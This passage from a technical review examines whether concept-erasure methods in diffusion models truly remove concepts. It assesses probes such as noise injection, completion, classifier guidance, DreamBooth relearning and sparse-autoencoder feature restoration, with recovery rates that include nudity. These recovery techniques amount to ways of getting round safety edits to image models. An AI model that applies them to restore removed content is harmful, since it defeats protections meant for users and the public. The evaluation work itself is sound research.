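| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 13.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
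| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| GA | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

GA and STEREO are the most resistant, but they also damage unrelated concepts the most. General damage can't explain all of their resistance, because GA's accuracy on unrelated concepts is 30% lower than UCE's, while its score on the noise probe is 88% lower.

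Lu and colleagues place UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u under the guidance account and GA under the likelihood account. Task Vector and STEREO don't fit neatly under either. For further support, Lu and colleagues gradually increased the strength of each erasure and looked at what the model generated in place of the concept. GA and Task Vector often converged on one replacement, while the ESD models generated varied images. This support is weak because, as they acknowledge, interference with guidance can also lead to a consistent replacement.

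### Adding noise instead of a picture

The noise probe prompts the erased model with the concept's name and injects fresh noise after every denoising step. Lu and colleagues modify the DDIM step as follows:

$$z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0+\sqrt{\big|1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\eta\sigma_t^2\big|}\;\epsilon_\theta+\eta\,\sigma_t\,\epsilon$$

Setting $\eta=0$ gives deterministic DDIM sampling, and $\eta=1$ gives ordinary random sampling. They try seven values from 1.0 to 1.85. Above 1, the latent contains more noise than the network was trained to handle at that step. In the earlier example of inversion, where $\bar\alpha$ goes from 0.8 back to 0.9, the noise should have a variance of 0.1, but at $\eta=1.85$ it has about 0.19. The expression under the root would also be negative there, so they take its absolute value.

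The noise probe is based on the idea that an eraser may only steer the model away from churches, so random noise may push it back onto a path that leads to one. For selected prompts and seeds, the probe produced a church from UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u models when textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk both failed. On average, however, textual inversion recovers more than the noise probe from all three models. Church is also an easy target because ESD removes so few churches in the first place.

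This is still cleaner evidence than a rebuilt picture. The tester supplies no image, so an untrained network could not pass by copying one, and apart from classifier errors, a church can only come from the weights and the prompt.

The percentages need more care, because Lu and colleagues run the probe several times and keep the image with the highest CLIP score for the concept. Repeated tries help any sampler. UCE models draw the concept in 4.4% of ordinary images, so if they made seven independent tries, at least one would succeed in up to

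$$1-(1-0.044)^7\approx 27\%$$

of cases. The noise probe's 21.9% for UCE is lower than that. For ESD-x the same calculation gives up to 23%, against 30.7% for the probe, and for ESD-u up to 7%, against 27.7%. The injected noise therefore seems to matter for ESD-u, but the gain for UCE may come entirely from choosing the best of several images. A fair comparison would give the ordinary sampler the same number of seeds and the same selection.

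Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that the noise gives the model a positive probability of drawing the concept. The proof assumes that traces of the concept remain, so it can't show that they do. The conclusion is also too weak, since Gaussian noise gives any network some chance of producing almost any image.

### Completing a picture that another model began

In the completion test, the unerased model starts a picture of the concept, and the erased model finishes it. In Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, the image's weight in the latent is only about 0.13 after five of 50 steps and about 0.21 after ten. The erased model therefore receives a rough layout with hardly any detail.

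When the unerased model ran the first five steps, UCE models finished 42.7% of the pictures as the erased concept, compared with 78.0% for the unerased model. UCE models drew the concept in only 4.4% of images when they started from noise, so much of the edit's effect must come in those first steps. RECE models reached 36.5%, although UnlearnDiffAtk had succeeded against them only 7.2% of the time. STEREO's rate rose from 3.2% to 21.2% when the unerased model ran for ten steps instead of five, so its result depends heavily on how much of the picture the unerased model draws.

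Inpainting gives the model far more information. The erased models scored between 61.7% and 69.1%, and the unerased model scored 77.7%, but the classifier sees the whole picture, including the part that was never masked. GA scored 61.7% even though it drew little or nothing meaningful in the masked area. Inversion has a similar but more serious weakness, because its seed can carry information about every part of the picture.

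### Steering with a classifier

Classifier guidance steers the model without using text. Lu and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate the probability that a noisy latent shows the concept. At each denoising step, they computed the direction in which that probability rises fastest and moved the latent that way, scaling the shift to the current noise level.

A summary of *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* lists the recovery rates for six of the methods:

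| Method | Classifier guidance | With extra noise |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 45.6% | 75.6% |
| ESD-x | 47.8% | 73.3% |
| RECE | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| Task Vector | 30.2% | 35.1% |
| STEREO | 5.8% | 20.3% |
| GA | 3.7% | 4.1% |

The classifier has learned what the concept looks like, so its push might create the concept in a model that had lost it. As a rough check, GA's rate stays near 4% with the same kind of classifier, so the push alone is rarely enough, at least in a network as damaged as GA's. Task Vector's rate is 30.2%, but textual inversion had recovered the concept from it in only 6.2% of images, which suggests that prompt tests can miss concepts a model still holds.

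### How quickly the model relearns

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) change the weights of models erased with UCE and ESD and see whether the concept returns. One of their two probes uses DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new subject from a handful of pictures. They fine-tune the erased model on pictures of the erased concept with the prompt "a photo of a $v_*$", where $v_*$ is a new, rare word. A second loss term, computed on pictures of a broader class, keeps the model from overfitting.

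The other probe reverses ESD. It trains the model to imitate the target

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c^*)+\gamma\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

where $c$ might be "a photo of a church" and $c^*$ "a photo of a building". The bracket is the direction from no prompt towards churches, which ESD subtracts and this probe adds. The formula uses $\theta$ rather than the symbol for the edited weights, which suggests that the unerased model supplies the predictions. If so, the erased model is learning churches from a teacher that can draw them.

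Liu and Zhang report that erased concepts often return with high visual fidelity after minimal fine-tuning. Weng and colleagues cite a similar finding by George and colleagues (2025), who revived erased concepts with a few samples.

The return of an erased concept after DreamBooth fine-tuning is weak evidence that the model had kept it, because DreamBooth is designed to teach models new concepts. The amount of training needed is more informative. If the weights that produce towers, arches and stained glass are intact, fine-tuning only has to restore their link to the text. That should take fewer updates or fewer pictures than learning those features again.

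Judging whether an erased model relearns a concept fast therefore requires comparing it with a model that never learned the concept, fine-tuned on the same pictures with the same number of updates. For Van Gogh, that could be Blank Canvas Diffusion. The test should measure how often the concept appears in new images, not in copies of the training pictures. If fine-tuning an erased model on five photographs of village churches also brought back cathedrals with domes, the photographs alone would be unlikely to explain the cathedrals.

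Liu and Zhang propose, without such a comparison, that a concept is not genuinely removed if a small change to the weights and the prompt gives it a positive probability. They do not say what counts as small. In an idealised sampler, every network gives every region of image latents a positive probability, even before any fine-tuning, so a model that never learned churches would also fail this criterion.

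Another design avoids giving the model the answer. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a study of language models, fine-tuned them on unrelated maths problems. Scores on the forgotten subject rose for five of six unlearning methods, though for one of the five, general-knowledge scores also rose, so the gain was not specific to that subject. For images, one could fine-tune a model with churches erased on photographs without churches and check whether churches return. If they did, and a model that had never learned churches showed no comparable improvement, the erased model's weights would be the only plausible source.

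### Restoring a few inner features

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, leave the weights and prompts alone and change the activations inside the U-Net. They use sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express an activation as a combination of a few features out of thousands. Their procedure, called SAE-Audit, does more than read these features, because it also adds some of them to the erased model:

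1. Run both models on pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog on a busy pavement. Keep the cases in which the unerased model draws the cat and the erased model does not.
2. Train sparse autoencoders on the unerased model's activations at three points in the U-Net.
3. Find the features that respond to the concept in the unerased model but respond less after erasure.
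4. Add these features back at every sampling step, with the strength of the unerased model's response, and test on scenes not used in the earlier steps.

Each feature gets the score

$$V=A\,(1-R)$$

where $A$ is the size of its average response to the concept, relative to how much that response varies, and $R$ is the fraction that survives erasure. If the response falls from 2.0 to 0.5, $R$ is 0.25. The audit uses the ten highest-scoring features at each point, 30 in all. Because an autoencoder's decoder is linear apart from a constant, adding them amounts to adding one fixed vector at each point, the same for every prompt and seed.

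Shi and colleagues tried six erasure methods on 13 concepts. In 67 of the 78 combinations, erasure worked often enough for them to run the audit. The table gives average recovery rates for one of their two ways of choosing the three points.

| What they added | Objects | Styles | Characters and logos | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 weakened features | 68% | 24% | 17% | 66% |
| Average difference across all activations | 20% | 37% | 4% | 18% |
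| Features chosen for another concept | 4% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| Random features | 4% | 1% | 1% | 5% |

The two controls show that the choice of added features matters. Adding the 30 weakened features brought back Van Gogh's style in at most 15% of images, compared with 68% for the unerased model. Adding the average difference across all activations did bring his brushwork back, so the low rate reflects the choice of a few features and doesn't show that the style is gone.

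Three fixed vectors cannot describe a particular cat in a particular street, so the network must fill in most of the picture. But the vectors come from the unerased model, and they do carry the information that the picture should include a cat. Shi and colleagues found that the vectors can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. This result doesn't show how much information about the concept the erased model retains. Adding the same vectors to a network that never learned the concept of a cat would help to answer that, if its activations were comparable.

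The rates are also less reliable than they look in the table. Shi and colleagues call these results exploratory, because having already seen the test scenes influenced their choices. When they fixed everything in advance and generated new scenes for cats erased with UCE, they recovered the cat in 7 of 48 images (15%) and in none with random features. The exploratory rate was 76%. On a Flux model, 11 of 48 images passed with the chosen features and 8 of 48 with random ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

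Some images that the detector counted as successes showed only textures, such as cat fur without a cat. For the painter Seurat, the recovery rate on an ESD-x model fell from 94% to 19% when the classifier's options also included "a pointillist painting". A Van Gogh classifier could make the same kind of mistake on pictures rebuilt from inverted seeds.

### Where the rankings differ

Inversion and the other tests agree most about UCE and ESD. Rusanovsky and colleagues rebuilt pictures of erased concepts about as well with these models as with the unerased model, and the noise probe, completion and classifier guidance also bring erased concepts back. Several of these other tests give the model no picture, so they are better evidence than the rebuilt pictures that UCE and ESD leave much of a concept in place.

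The tests disagree most about STEREO. TINA rebuilt tench from a STEREO model in 72% of cases, slightly more often than from an ESD model, while the noise probe found erased concepts in only 1.1% of STEREO's images. Both results can be true, because inversion needs only one suitable seed per picture, however rare, whereas the noise probe finds the concept only by chance. STEREO may have shrunk the region of seeds that lead to a tench. It may instead have removed the concept, in which case the seed and a general ability to process images could explain the rebuilt tench.

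The order of the two versions of ESD also changes between tests. Textual inversion succeeds about twice as often on ESD-x as on ESD-u, but the noise probe does nearly as well on both. SAE-Audit met its recovery criterion for eight of 13 concepts with ESD-x, five with ESD-u and nine with UCE. ESD-x and UCE edit the layers where text enters the U-Net, and such edits may be easy to bypass by restoring features or learning a new embedding.

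### Which tests say something about probability mass

The most direct evidence comes from Shi and colleagues, who counted images while screening cases for the audit. They took the prompts and seeds that produced Van Gogh's style in the unerased model, without false alarms on the matching neutral prompts, and checked how often the erased model still produced it. The share was 21% for ESD-u, 27% for ESD-x, 31% for UCE and 66% for MACE, and 55% and 92% for the newer methods SDErasure and SPEED. TINA's scores for ESD and MACE on the same style were close, at 70% and 72%, so methods with similar inversion scores can differ widely in how often ordinary prompts produce the concept.

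The noise probe also draws at random, but it keeps only the best image, and estimating mass would require counting every image. With $\eta$ above 1, the estimate would apply only to that unusual sampler. Shi and colleagues reran the probe with one try per image and recovered the concept in 4% of cases on average. They tested only cases where the erased model had already failed to generate the concept, so this figure is not the mass under the prompt.

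Completion measures how often the erased model finishes the concept once it has reached a latent typical of the unerased model, but not how often it reaches such a latent by itself, so it captures only part of the erased model's probability mass on the concept. Classifier guidance and SAE-Audit change the sampling process, and relearning changes the weights, so their recovery rates do not estimate how often the erased model would generate the concept in normal use.

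None of these tests measures how often the concept appears under an empty prompt, which would distinguish the two accounts of erasure. UCE's edit hardly affects images generated without text, so the answer for UCE is almost certain without sampling. GA and STEREO do require sampling, and the count should include unrelated objects to show whether tench became rarer relative to other objects or the whole model got worse.
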